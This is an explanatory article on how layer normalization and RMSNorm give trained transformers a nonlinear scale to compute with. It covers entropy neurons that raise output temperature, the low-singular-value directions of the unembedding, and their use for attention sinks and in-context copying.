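# How trained transformers use normalization to compute: entropy neurons, massive activations and related mechanisms

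## How does normalization give a transformer something to compute with?

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The network keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text. Before a part of the network uses one of these lists, a step called normalization divides the list by a measure of how large its numbers are.

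Normalization is used to make training faster and steadier. Because it divides each token's vector by the vector's overall magnitude, a component that increases the magnitude also reduces the effect of everything already in the vector. Entropy neurons are the clearest example, since they lower a model's confidence this way. It is less clear whether massive activations, a handful of extreme values on a few tokens, also work by increasing the magnitude.

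### The parts of a transformer

The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, the list has 768 entries, so we can treat it as a 768-dimensional vector. The stream starts as a vector that represents the token, and every later component adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by adding its result.

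Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector from the current token's stream. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from the stream of each token up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's token. The head turns the scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

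The other main component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with an input vector w_in, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation n, and writes n times its output vector w_out to the stream. A neuron therefore always writes along the same line, in an amount set by n.

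After the last layer the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number per token of the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Attention heads also use softmax to turn scores into weights. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves its output unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a constant changes it. Much of what follows depends on this effect of scaling.

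Entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out the probabilities are, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has probability 1. For GPT-2's vocabulary, its maximum is about 10.8 nats, when all tokens are equally likely. The cross-entropy loss, which the model is trained to reduce, is −ln p for the token that came next, so the loss is small if the model confidently predicts that token and large if it confidently predicts another.

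To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers often replace its activation n with its average n̄ over a sample of text, then run the rest of the network as usual. This method, called mean ablation, removes the neuron's response to the particular input and keeps its constant contribution. For a neuron in the last layer, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the altered stream as x + (n̄ − n) w_out in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

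### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common forms to cut training time, and tested it mainly on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Applied to a residual stream x with d entries, the formula is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the d entries and σ² is their variance. The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

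Three years later Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their version divides by the root mean square alone:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Zhang and Sennrich found that models with RMSNorm performed comparably and ran 7% to 64% faster, depending on the model. RMSNorm has since become the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it. Below, s is the normalization scale, meaning the denominator in whichever formula a model uses.

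The original transformer applied LayerNorm after each component had added its output. Current models apply it before each component (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), so normalization acts only on the copy of the stream that the component reads, and the stream itself reaches the next layer at its full size.

Most of what LayerNorm does is linear, or nearly so. Subtracting the mean removes one fixed direction of the space, the one in which all entries are equal, and a single matrix P does that for every input. The gain is another fixed matrix, with γ on its diagonal. The bias is a constant. If the next component reads with a weight matrix M, then

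M · LayerNorm(x) = (M diag(γ) P) x / s + M β

The product in brackets is a fixed matrix and Mβ is a fixed vector, so an analyst can compute both once and use them in place of the separate centring, gain and bias operations. Interpretability researchers call this folding. Folding cannot absorb the division, because s depends on x. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, contrast this with batch normalization, an earlier method that uses fixed estimates of mean and variance after training and so reduces to a linear map.

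So normalization gives a trained transformer an extra nonlinear operation at every point where a component reads its input. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that layer normalization affects which functions a transformer can express, including certain attention patterns, and that some proofs depend on it. This means a network could compute with normalization's division, but it doesn't show that trained networks do.

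### One divisor for everything in the stream

Suppose a stream has only four entries, (3, 3, 3, 3), and RMSNorm has a gain of 1. The root mean square is 3, so a component that reads the first entry gets 3/3 = 1. If another component then adds 10 to the fourth entry, the stream becomes (3, 3, 3, 13) and its root mean square rises to √(196/4) = 7. The component reading the first entry now gets 3/7, about 0.43, although that entry is still 3.

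The same happens in any number of dimensions. If a component adds a vector δ to the stream x, the squared length of the stream becomes

|x + δ|² = |x|² + 2 x·δ + |δ|²

and under RMSNorm s is that length divided by √d. (Under LayerNorm the same holds once the mean is gone.) When δ is perpendicular to x the middle term vanishes and s grows by the factor √(1 + |δ|²/|x|²). A write one tenth as long as the stream then raises s by only half a per cent. A write as long as the stream itself raises it by 41%, which cuts every reading in an untouched direction to 71% of its former value. A component that works through this channel alone, in a direction the stream does not already occupy, therefore has to write a lot. The middle term offers a cheaper route when the stream already has a large part along δ: adding to that part raises s quickly, and writing against it lowers s and strengthens all the other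 readings.

Multiplying the whole stream by a positive factor α doesn't change RMSNorm's output. Zhang and Sennrich note that RMS(αx) = α RMS(x), so the factor cancels. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output of RMSNorm lies on one ellipsoid determined by γ alone. Normalization removes the stream's length and keeps only its direction, so a component can shrink the rest of the stream's contribution to the normalized output only by changing the proportions within the stream.

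Each token has its own s, which is recomputed at each normalization step. A write to one token's stream therefore affects every later value of s for that token, but cannot directly rescale another token's stream. Baroni and colleagues conclude that each component affects almost every later component in the model through the scale. This makes it harder to explain a model as a set of parts with a few connections between them.

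### What a larger scale does to the prediction

The unembedding matrix reads the stream through a final normalization, so the folded formula applies to it as well:

logits = W x / s + b

W is the unembedding matrix with the centring and gain folded in, and b is a fixed vector with one entry per vocabulary token. Because x is a sum of component outputs, the first term splits into one piece per component. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the logits of RMSNorm models this way. All the pieces are multiplied by the same factor 1/s.

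To raise s while leaving W x alone, a component must write in a direction that W maps to almost nothing. With b = 0, every logit then shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a three-token vocabulary has logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Doubling s changes the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The entropy rises to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. The ranking stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.68 if the leading token is right and falls from 2.41 to 1.68 if the last token is right. A larger scale therefore acts as a hedge, because it adds some loss to good predictions and removes more from bad ones.

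As s grows without limit, the logits approach b and the output approaches softmax(b), which is uniform only if b has the same value for every token. RMSNorm has no β, so if the unembedding has no bias either, b is zero and the limit is uniform. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so its limit depends on the learned value of β.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. In GPT-2 small, a token's entry in b, which is the inner product of β with that token's output vector, has a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the token occurs in the training text. They then deleted β and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of the corpus. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small. With β deleted, it was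 0.34 in GPT-2 medium and only 0.17 in the large and XL versions. So in the smallest GPT-2 a growing scale pulls the output towards a distribution that favours common words, and in the bigger ones this bias matters much less. In RMSNorm models without an output bias, any preference for common words has to be in the residual stream, so a growing s shrinks it along with everything else.

If b varies across tokens, changing s can change their ranking as well as the model's confidence. Suppose W x / s is (2, 1, 0) and b is (0, 0, 1.5). The logits are then 2, 1 and 1.5, so the first token leads. Doubling s changes them to 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the third token leads. Increasing s also need not raise entropy if softmax(b) is more sharply peaked than the current prediction.

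The scale can also carry more specific information. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters and a stream of 16 entries, on an artificial language whose tokens come in shuffled triples of one cause and its two effects. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one effect token makes the corresponding cause 80% likely, and two that agree make it 94% likely. Good prediction therefore requires both the direction and the amount of the evidence. They report that after attention one coordinate of the stream carries the direction, and that the models count the observed variables using the final LayerNorm, which turns the belief in the stream into an approximate Bayesian posterior. Networks this small prove little about large language models, but they learned this counting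 in training.

### Telling a use of normalization from a side effect

Every write changes s a little, so a changed scale is no evidence that a mechanism depends on it. Three tests are more informative.

One test is to freeze the scale. An experimenter alters a component, say by mean ablation, and measures the change in the output twice, once with s taking its new value (the full effect) and once with s held at its old value (the frozen-scale effect). The part of the effect that disappears under freezing is norm-mediated. In the four-entry example above, the first reading falls from 1 to 0.43 when s can change and stays at 1 when s is frozen. Stolfo and colleagues use this test to measure how last-layer neurons affect the loss, and report 1 minus the ratio of frozen-scale to full effect. The ratio needs careful interpretation because it exceeds 1 whenever the change in scale offsets part of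 the neuron's direct effect. The test is simpler in the last layer because a neuron's output there passes through only the final normalization and the unembedding. For a neuron in an earlier layer, an experimenter must choose which of many later scales to freeze, and the components in between also respond to the change.

Another test looks at where the component writes. If later components barely read that direction linearly, the direct route is nearly closed and the scale is the obvious route left. "Barely" needs a baseline, because in a space of hundreds of dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular anyway. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, supplies one. For a component that writes with matrix A and another that reads with matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

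C = ‖RA‖ / (‖R‖ ‖A‖)

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Under random orientation C² averages exactly 1/d, which for GPT-2 small puts C near 0.036. Avoidance means a value clearly below that. A low C does not show that the component matters at all, however: a useless neuron could write into an unread direction too. The coefficient also leaves out the scale by construction, so two components with C = 0 can still affect each other through s.

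The most drastic test is to remove the division from the model and see whether the mechanism still works. Baroni and colleagues did this to all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing s with a fixed average at one normalization step after another and training the model further in between. If a mechanism needs s to vary, it should stop working. But the extra training can change the mechanism or let other parts of the network take over its function, so Baroni and colleagues also trained comparison models for the same number of steps with normalization left in place. The test most directly shows whether a mechanism can work without a variable scale. How much the original model relied on that scale has to be inferred.

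A use of normalization is deliberate only in the sense that training selected it, meaning that the weights that produce the effect are there because the effect lowered the loss. Stolfo and colleagues argue that training selected entropy neurons in this way. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, yet these neurons have unusually large output weights with little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay should have shrunk those weights if they did nothing, so they are probably useful in some other way. I think this argument is right, but it supports only the claim that the weights are useful somehow. Showing that training selected their effect on the scale in particular requires the tests above and evidence that this effect improves predictions on ordinary text.

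## How can a neuron lower confidence without changing the prediction?

A last-layer neuron has no general way to lower confidence by acting on the logits directly. It writes along w_out, so whenever it fires it adds some multiple of the same pattern, W w_out, to the logits. A pattern that lowers "Paris" would flatten a prediction where "Paris" is the top token, but it wouldn't help where "glass" is. Flattening a prediction regardless of the top token requires multiplying all the logits by a number between zero and one. A neuron can only add to the logits, so the final normalization has to do the multiplying.

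When the neuron fires, it adds n w_out to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero, so W x hardly changes. But the addition increases the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization scale s rises and every logit shrinks by the same factor. The gaps between logits shrink too, so the entropy rises while the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) proposed this mechanism for a neuron in GPT-2 medium and compared it to raising the softmax temperature. Baroni and colleagues described the same steps and called such neurons confidence neurons.

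A neuron that raises all the logits equally also has no direct effect on the prediction, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Stolfo and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the vocabulary from the unembedding before they measure which directions it barely reads.

### The equivalent temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

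A T above 1 flattens the distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it. People who generate text with language models set T by hand to control how varied the output is. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses T to correct overconfident classifiers.

In a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, an ideal entropy neuron changes the temperature exactly. Suppose that before the neuron fires, the stream x has length r and lies entirely in directions that the unembedding reads. The neuron adds a perpendicular, unread vector of length u = |n| |w_out|. As with any perpendicular write, the scale grows by the factor √(1 + u²/r²), from s to s′. W x is the same as before, which gives

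z′ = W x / s′ = z · (s / s′) = z / T, with T = √(1 + u²/r²)

The temperature T therefore depends only on the ratio of the write's length, u, to the length of the readable part of the stream, r. A temperature of T requires u = r√(T² − 1), which is 0.46 r for T = 1.1 and 1.73 r for T = 2.

The same formula works for LayerNorm without a bias if r and u are the lengths after LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Zhang and Sennrich note that RMSNorm and LayerNorm are the same when the mean is zero.

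The neuron's T changes from token to token because both the neuron's activation and r change, whereas a user's temperature setting normally stays fixed throughout a text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites several attempts to improve calibration by having a neural network choose the temperature for each input. An entropy neuron does something similar inside the model.

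Mattei and Loureiro also prove that entropy always rises with temperature. With β = 1/T, the derivative is

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where the variance weights each token's logit by its current probability. The variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the entropy. The formula also gives the speed of the change. When one token has nearly all the probability the variance is close to zero, so a slightly larger scale hardly affects the entropy.

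They also show why scaling is a good way to hedge. Suppose the original distribution has a single most likely token and gives every token nonzero probability. Then, of all distributions with a given entropy, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original can be obtained by rescaling the original logits. An ideal entropy neuron therefore changes the distribution as little as possible for the entropy it adds.

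These results apply to one prediction at a time. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model of two-token texts in which, over some range, raising the temperature at each step lowers the entropy of the whole text. The second token is hard to predict after the likelier first token but nearly certain after the other one. A higher temperature makes that other first token more common, so more texts have a nearly certain second token.

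### A prediction over three tokens

Suppose three tokens have logits 6, 4 and 2. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy is 0.44 nats. The neuron then writes an unread vector of length r√3, so T = √(1 + 3) = 2. Dividing the logits by T gives 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats.

The loss when token y turns out to be the true next token is

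loss(y) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j / T) − z_y / T

| True next token | Loss at T = 1 | Loss at T = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (logit 6) | 0.14 | 0.41 | +0.26 |
| Second (logit 4) | 2.14 | 1.41 | −0.74 |
| Third (logit 2) | 4.14 | 2.41 | −1.74 |

Lowering confidence raises the loss by about a quarter of a nat when the top-ranked token is correct. It lowers the loss by nearly three times that amount when the second-ranked token is correct, and by more than six times that amount when the third is.

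Whether the hedge lowers the average loss depends on how often the top token is right. Suppose the top token is right a fraction q of the time and the third token is right otherwise. The two temperatures give the same average loss when 0.265 q = 1.735 (1 − q), so q is about 0.87. The hedge lowers the average loss only when q is below this value. If the second token is the only alternative, the break-even point is lower, at about 0.74, because the loss from a mistake is smaller to begin with.

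The 0.87 is close to the top token's original probability of 0.867 only by coincidence. If each token came up as often as the model predicts, doubling the temperature would raise the average loss by 0.12 nats. In the break-even case, the third token comes up 13% of the time, although the model gives it a probability of 1.6%. So raising the temperature lowers the average loss only if the model is overconfident without it.

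At the break-even point, where the top token is right 87% of the time and the third token otherwise, the average loss is 0.67 nats at both T = 1 and T = 2, but 0.64 at about T = 1.37. The loss is lowest when the average logit of the true tokens equals the average logit under the model's own probabilities, a condition from which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* derives temperature scaling. Here the true tokens have an average logit of 5.47. The model's own average falls from 5.70 at T = 1 to 5.15 at T = 2, and equals 5.47 at about T = 1.37. To reach this temperature, the neuron would write a vector about 0.94 times as long as the readable part. A useful entropy neuron therefore needs an activation that varies with the amount of overconfidence, since a fixed write would often lower confidence too much or too little.

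### When the write also reaches the logits

In a real model, the output weights always read at least some of what the neuron writes. If the neuron adds a vector δ and there is no output bias, the new logits are W(x + δ)/s′, where s′ is the new scale. Dividing every logit by s′ can't change their order, so any change must come from Wδ. In the three-token example, Wδ would have to raise the second token's logit relative to the first's by more than 2, measured at the old scale, to reverse their order. If the leading logits were 6 and 5.9, just over 0.1 would be enough.

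Small effects on the logits can therefore matter, and those from the directions that the unembedding amplifies least matter more than their size suggests. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the residual stream's content there with its average over other documents, then compared this with changes of the same size in random directions. The normalization scale stayed fixed, so the changes could affect the logits only directly. Changes in the least-amplified directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

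This is because a measure of how far the logits move counts every token equally, and nearly all tokens are implausible in any context. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mostly on the gap between "cup" and "glass". Xu found that a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens lies in the least-read directions. But the effect was uneven across documents. The prediction changed more than it did under random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

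Xu did not test entropy neurons, and the result may not apply to them, because each one writes along a single line, whereas Xu changed the content of many directions at once. The result still weakens the inference from a small effect on the logits to a small direct effect on the prediction. Freezing the scale tests the size of that direct effect more directly. In GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, Stolfo and colleagues attribute about 80% of entropy neurons' effect on the loss to the change in scale, so about a fifth of the effect remains when the scale is frozen. In the Pythia and Gemma models they studied, the change in scale explains only 30% to 40% of the effect, so the temperature formula is at best a rough description of those neurons.

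### When a bias follows the normalization

With a bias b after the normalization, as in GPT-2, the neuron divides only z − b by T, and the new logits are

z′ = (z − b)/T + b = z/T + (1 − 1/T) b

So the neuron raises the temperature and also mixes in some of the bias. The second token overtakes the first if (T − 1)(b₂ − b₁) is larger than z₁ − z₂. In the example with T = 2, b₂ would have to exceed b₁ by more than 2. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that multiplying the logits by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed bias keeps the top token the same for every input only if the bias is equal for all tokens and the matrix just rescales the logits and shifts them all by the same amount.

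Kobayashi and colleagues also measured how deleting GPT-2's bias affects perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. A change in scale therefore differs most from a pure change in temperature in the smallest model.

### When the stream already has unread content

The derivation assumed a stream with no unread content before the neuron fired. Suppose instead that it already has a component m along the neuron's direction, which can be positive or negative, and let u be negative when the neuron writes the opposite way. The temperature relative to the earlier prediction is then

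T = √( (r² + (m + u)²) / (r² + m²) )

When two neurons each write r√3, T is 3.6 if they write along the same direction with the same sign, and 2.6 if their directions are perpendicular. An entropy neuron's effect therefore depends on what the others have written.

If m and u have opposite signs, the neuron's write can shorten the stream and make the model more confident. If the logits are again 6, 4 and 2, but the stream already contains r√3 of unread content, a neuron that removes all of it gives T = 1/2 and logits 12, 8 and 4. The top token's probability rises from 0.87 to 0.98, and the entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.09 nats.

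Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that behaves like this in GPT-2 medium and called it an anti-entropy neuron. Its output vector points almost opposite to that of the entropy neuron they had identified (cosine −0.886), and increasing its activation lowered both the scale and the average entropy. This is consistent with the residual stream usually having content along the entropy neuron's direction, because otherwise the anti-entropy neuron would have little to cancel.

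Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases in which increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and they suggested that the mechanism may be more complicated. This would happen if the residual stream already contained a component opposite in sign to the neuron's output. A bias or a direct effect on the logits could also cause it, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

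A longer write can always increase hedging by raising T further, but a neuron can sharpen the prediction only until it has cancelled the content along its direction. Writing more after that lengthens the stream again. T is therefore lowest when m + u = 0, where it equals 1/√(1 + m²/r²). At u = −2m the scale returns to its original value, and beyond that the anti-entropy neuron lowers confidence. If the stream has nothing along the neuron's direction, m = 0 and no write in that direction can sharpen the prediction. Unread content in other directions further limits sharpening, because it adds to the scale and the neuron cannot remove it.

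## Why does the output matrix have directions it barely reads?

An entropy neuron needs a direction that the unembedding barely reads, but such a direction need not exist. GPT-2 small's unembedding maps the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to 50,257, so it could keep every direction distinct, whereas a matrix that maps to fewer dimensions must lose some information.

Each row of the unembedding W is one token's vector. The dot product of that vector with the stream gives the token's logit, before dividing by s and adding the bias. W maps a direction to zero only if the direction is perpendicular to all 50,257 token vectors, and these directions form the null space of W. Suppose the stream has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. If the token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any nonzero write changes at least one dot product. If they are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), a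 write of (5, −5) changes none, because every token weights the two entries equally.

The singular value decomposition shows how close a matrix comes to having one. It factors W as

W = U Σ Vᵀ, so that W v_i = σ_i u_i

The columns v_i of V are 768 perpendicular unit vectors in the stream, and the columns u_i of U are perpendicular unit vectors over the vocabulary. Σ holds the singular values σ_i, sorted from largest to smallest. Adding v_i to the stream changes the logits by σ_i u_i, so σ_i measures how strongly W reads that direction.

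Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of GPT-2 small's W drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755, which leaves about a dozen directions that W hardly reads. They call these directions an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons they examined write almost exclusively into it. By contrast, if the entries of W were independent random numbers with equal variance, all its singular values would lie roughly between √50,257 − √768 and √50,257 + √768 times the standard deviation, so the smallest would be about 78% of the largest.

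### Zeros that come from centring

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the direction in which all entries are equal. This direction therefore has exactly zero effect on the logits, regardless of training. An entropy neuron can't use it, because LayerNorm removes anything written along it before computing s. Stolfo and colleagues remove this component from each neuron's output vector before comparing the vector with the singular directions, so it can't explain the match they found. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so in models that use it, this direction isn't forced to have zero effect.

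A direction that raises every logit by the same amount can have a large singular value in the original unembedding matrix, but subtracting the vocabulary average from the matrix reduces that value to zero. An entropy neuron could use such a direction, because writing along it still changes s. Whether a model has such a direction depends on its trained weights.

The other small singular values also come from trained weights, including the gain γ. If γ is nearly zero for some coordinate, that coordinate has little effect on the logits, regardless of the other weights in the unembedding.

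Xu removed both kinds of zero caused by centring before decomposing the unembeddings of Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. The remaining singular values decline smoothly into the weakest 5%, apart from some near-zero values in Qwen. So not every model has the sharp drop seen in GPT-2 small, and without one, researchers have to choose where the effective null space begins.

### How much of a neuron's output goes there

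Stolfo and colleagues measure a neuron's use of the effective null space by

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

where the columns of V₀ are the k directions with the smallest singular values. A neuron that writes only into those directions has ρ = 1. Since ρ is a ratio of lengths and it is squared lengths that add up, a neuron with ρ = 0.9 has 81% of its squared length inside the null space and 19% outside.

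A randomly oriented vector has on average k/d of its squared length in any k directions, so the chance level of ρ is about √(k/d). This is 0.125 for GPT-2 small with k = 12, and 0.10 for LLaMA2 7B with k = 40, which is about 1% of its 4,096 directions. Values far above these are unlikely to occur by chance. If all 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer pointed in random directions, the largest ρ would be about 0.22.

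The choice of k is partly arbitrary. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) also starts the null space at a sharp drop in the singular values, but finds 40 directions for GPT-2 small.

| Source | Model | k | Share of directions | Chance level of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 12 | 1.6% | 0.125 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B | 40 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
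| Tighidet and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 40 | 5.2% | 0.23 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 96 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 | 48 | 2.3% | 0.15 |

Increasing k can't lower ρ, and it raises the chance level. In GPT-2 small, a ρ of 0.3 is 2.4 times chance with k = 12 but only 1.3 times chance with k = 40, so values from the two papers aren't comparable. It is also odd that four models from different families have a sharp drop at exactly the same fraction of their directions. A common rule or rounding probably explains part of this.

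The cutoff matters little for a neuron whose ρ is already close to 1 at k = 12. It matters more for neurons with middling values, and for models whose singular values decline smoothly. Wang's coupling coefficient avoids the choice. Applied to W and w_out, its square is

C² = Σ σ_i² c_i² / Σ σ_i²

where c_i is the cosine between w_out and v_i. Each direction then counts according to how strongly W reads it, and there is no line between read and unread.

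### Dropout and other explanations

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout helps create the null space. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, so a network does better if it stores the same information in several coordinates. The unembedding can then give those coordinates similar weights and average them. In an extreme case, with token vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both coordinates have the same weights, so the difference between them has no effect on the logits.

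A test of this compared two versions of Pythia 160M, identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. The dropout version's output matrix had generally lower singular values, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest.

This fits the explanation, but one pair of models isn't enough to confirm it. The smallest singular values might vary this much between runs of the same version, and we would need several runs of each to know. Even if dropout did cause the difference, redundancy may not be the reason. We could test that directly by checking whether the weakest directions are differences between coordinates that carry the same information. The comparison also covers only singular values, so the claim that dropout produces more entropy neurons remains a conjecture.

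Word frequencies are another possible explanation. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under its assumptions, that the eigenvalues of the embedding covariance fall off by the same power law as token probabilities. That would produce a gradual decline like the one Xu found, but not a sudden drop after 755 directions.

GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to produce logits, so studies of its embeddings are also relevant here. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) finds that about 10 to 30 of this matrix's singular values are unusually large and that the rest fit a law from random matrix theory. But that law uses a covariance estimated from the same matrix, and the analysis leaves out the gain γ, so I don't think we can learn much from the fit about the weakest dozen directions.

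Xu suggests that next-token training could produce the small singular values. In simplified models, the output weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing, while those that set the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. The directions that separate plausible tokens would then have the smallest singular values but still be useful. In all ten models Xu tested, changing the weakest 5% of directions has an effect more concentrated on the two leading tokens than changing the strongest 5% does. Xu could not establish the other part of this explanation, that the strongest directions exclude implausible tokens.

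The spectrum's shape also differs in other recent models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and lists the tokens that each direction affects most. Gemma-2-2B's singular values fall in steps, and many of its directions relate to English spelling from before the nineteenth century, so a step in the spectrum need not mark the start of a null space.

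None of these explanations requires entropy neurons. Training could have left some directions weakly read for other reasons, and the neurons could have started using them later. Measuring singular values and ρ at checkpoints throughout training could show whether the weakly read directions or the neurons came first.

### The first token uses the same directions

The weakly read directions have a second known use, in layers well before the output. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) sorted the unembedding's singular directions in LLaMA2 models into 20 equal bands, which gives 256 directions per band in the 13B model. Cancedda then deleted selected bands from the residual stream, or from the output of a single MLP layer, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts.

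When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 of the 13B model (counting from 0), the loss stayed high until the filter let the last band through, which suggests that this band holds more than noise. As long as the filter kept it, many other bands could be removed. After layer 12, deleting the five bands just before the last one, a quarter of all directions, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

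The MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector into the residual stream of the first token, almost entirely within the last band. Attention heads with nothing useful to copy then attend to this token, which makes it an attention sink. The vector stays until the last few layers remove it. Weakly read directions are suitable for holding it because a large vector there hardly affects the logits.

To test whether tokens other than the first also needed the band, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the residual stream between different prompts, at the same layer and position. The swap left the first token unchanged because it was the same in every prompt. Swapping the last band at all the other tokens did not raise the loss unusually, but deleting it at the first token alone did. Cancedda concluded that the band mainly supports attention sinks.

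The experiments cover only LLaMA2 models before fine-tuning, and one finding remains unexplained. Some later tokens also receive a lot of attention, and from about layer 13 an unusually large share of their stream lies in the last band. Yet their streams are nearly perpendicular to the first token's, so the band holds more than one kind of content.

### What these directions can carry

Other components may still read a direction that the unembedding barely reads. Cancedda found that attention heads and MLP layers differ greatly in how much they read from and write to the last band. Up to the last layer, a component could store a separate number along each weak direction for a later component to read.

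Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues found evidence in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) that this happens at tokens other than the first. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again, which models normally copy almost perfectly. Then they took the 5% of directions that the output matrix reads least and swapped the activations along them between sequences, over four consecutive layers, leaving the first token unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell by up to 95%. Copying stayed largely intact when they instead swapped a set of moderately read directions, chosen to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

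They found a similar pattern when a passage contradicted a known fact. Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. This fell to 22% when they shuffled the weak directions between tokens in layers 20 to 23, but only to 81% when they shuffled the moderately read directions instead. Answers to factual questions without a passage hardly changed.

This conflicts with Cancedda's exchange experiment less than it might seem to. In both studies, scrambling the band at tokens other than the first did limited harm to the average loss. Copying from context is a more specific test than average loss, and the studies used different models.

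Kuleshova and colleagues restored the stream's original length after each exchange, but this doesn't rule out an effect through normalization. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the stream's overall length, so if the new content is longer than the old, everything else is still scaled down. A cleaner test would use new content of the same length as the content it replaces. Still, a change in scale alone seems unlikely to stop copying almost completely, so I think the layers probably read specific information from these directions, though how they use it is unknown.

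The last MLP layer can use these directions in fewer ways than earlier layers can, because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it. With RMSNorm and no output bias, content that W doesn't read at all affects the logits only through the normalization scale. If there are twelve unread dimensions, their values affect the logits only through the sum of their squares, so reversing all their signs changes nothing. All the entropy neurons together therefore set a single temperature for each prediction.

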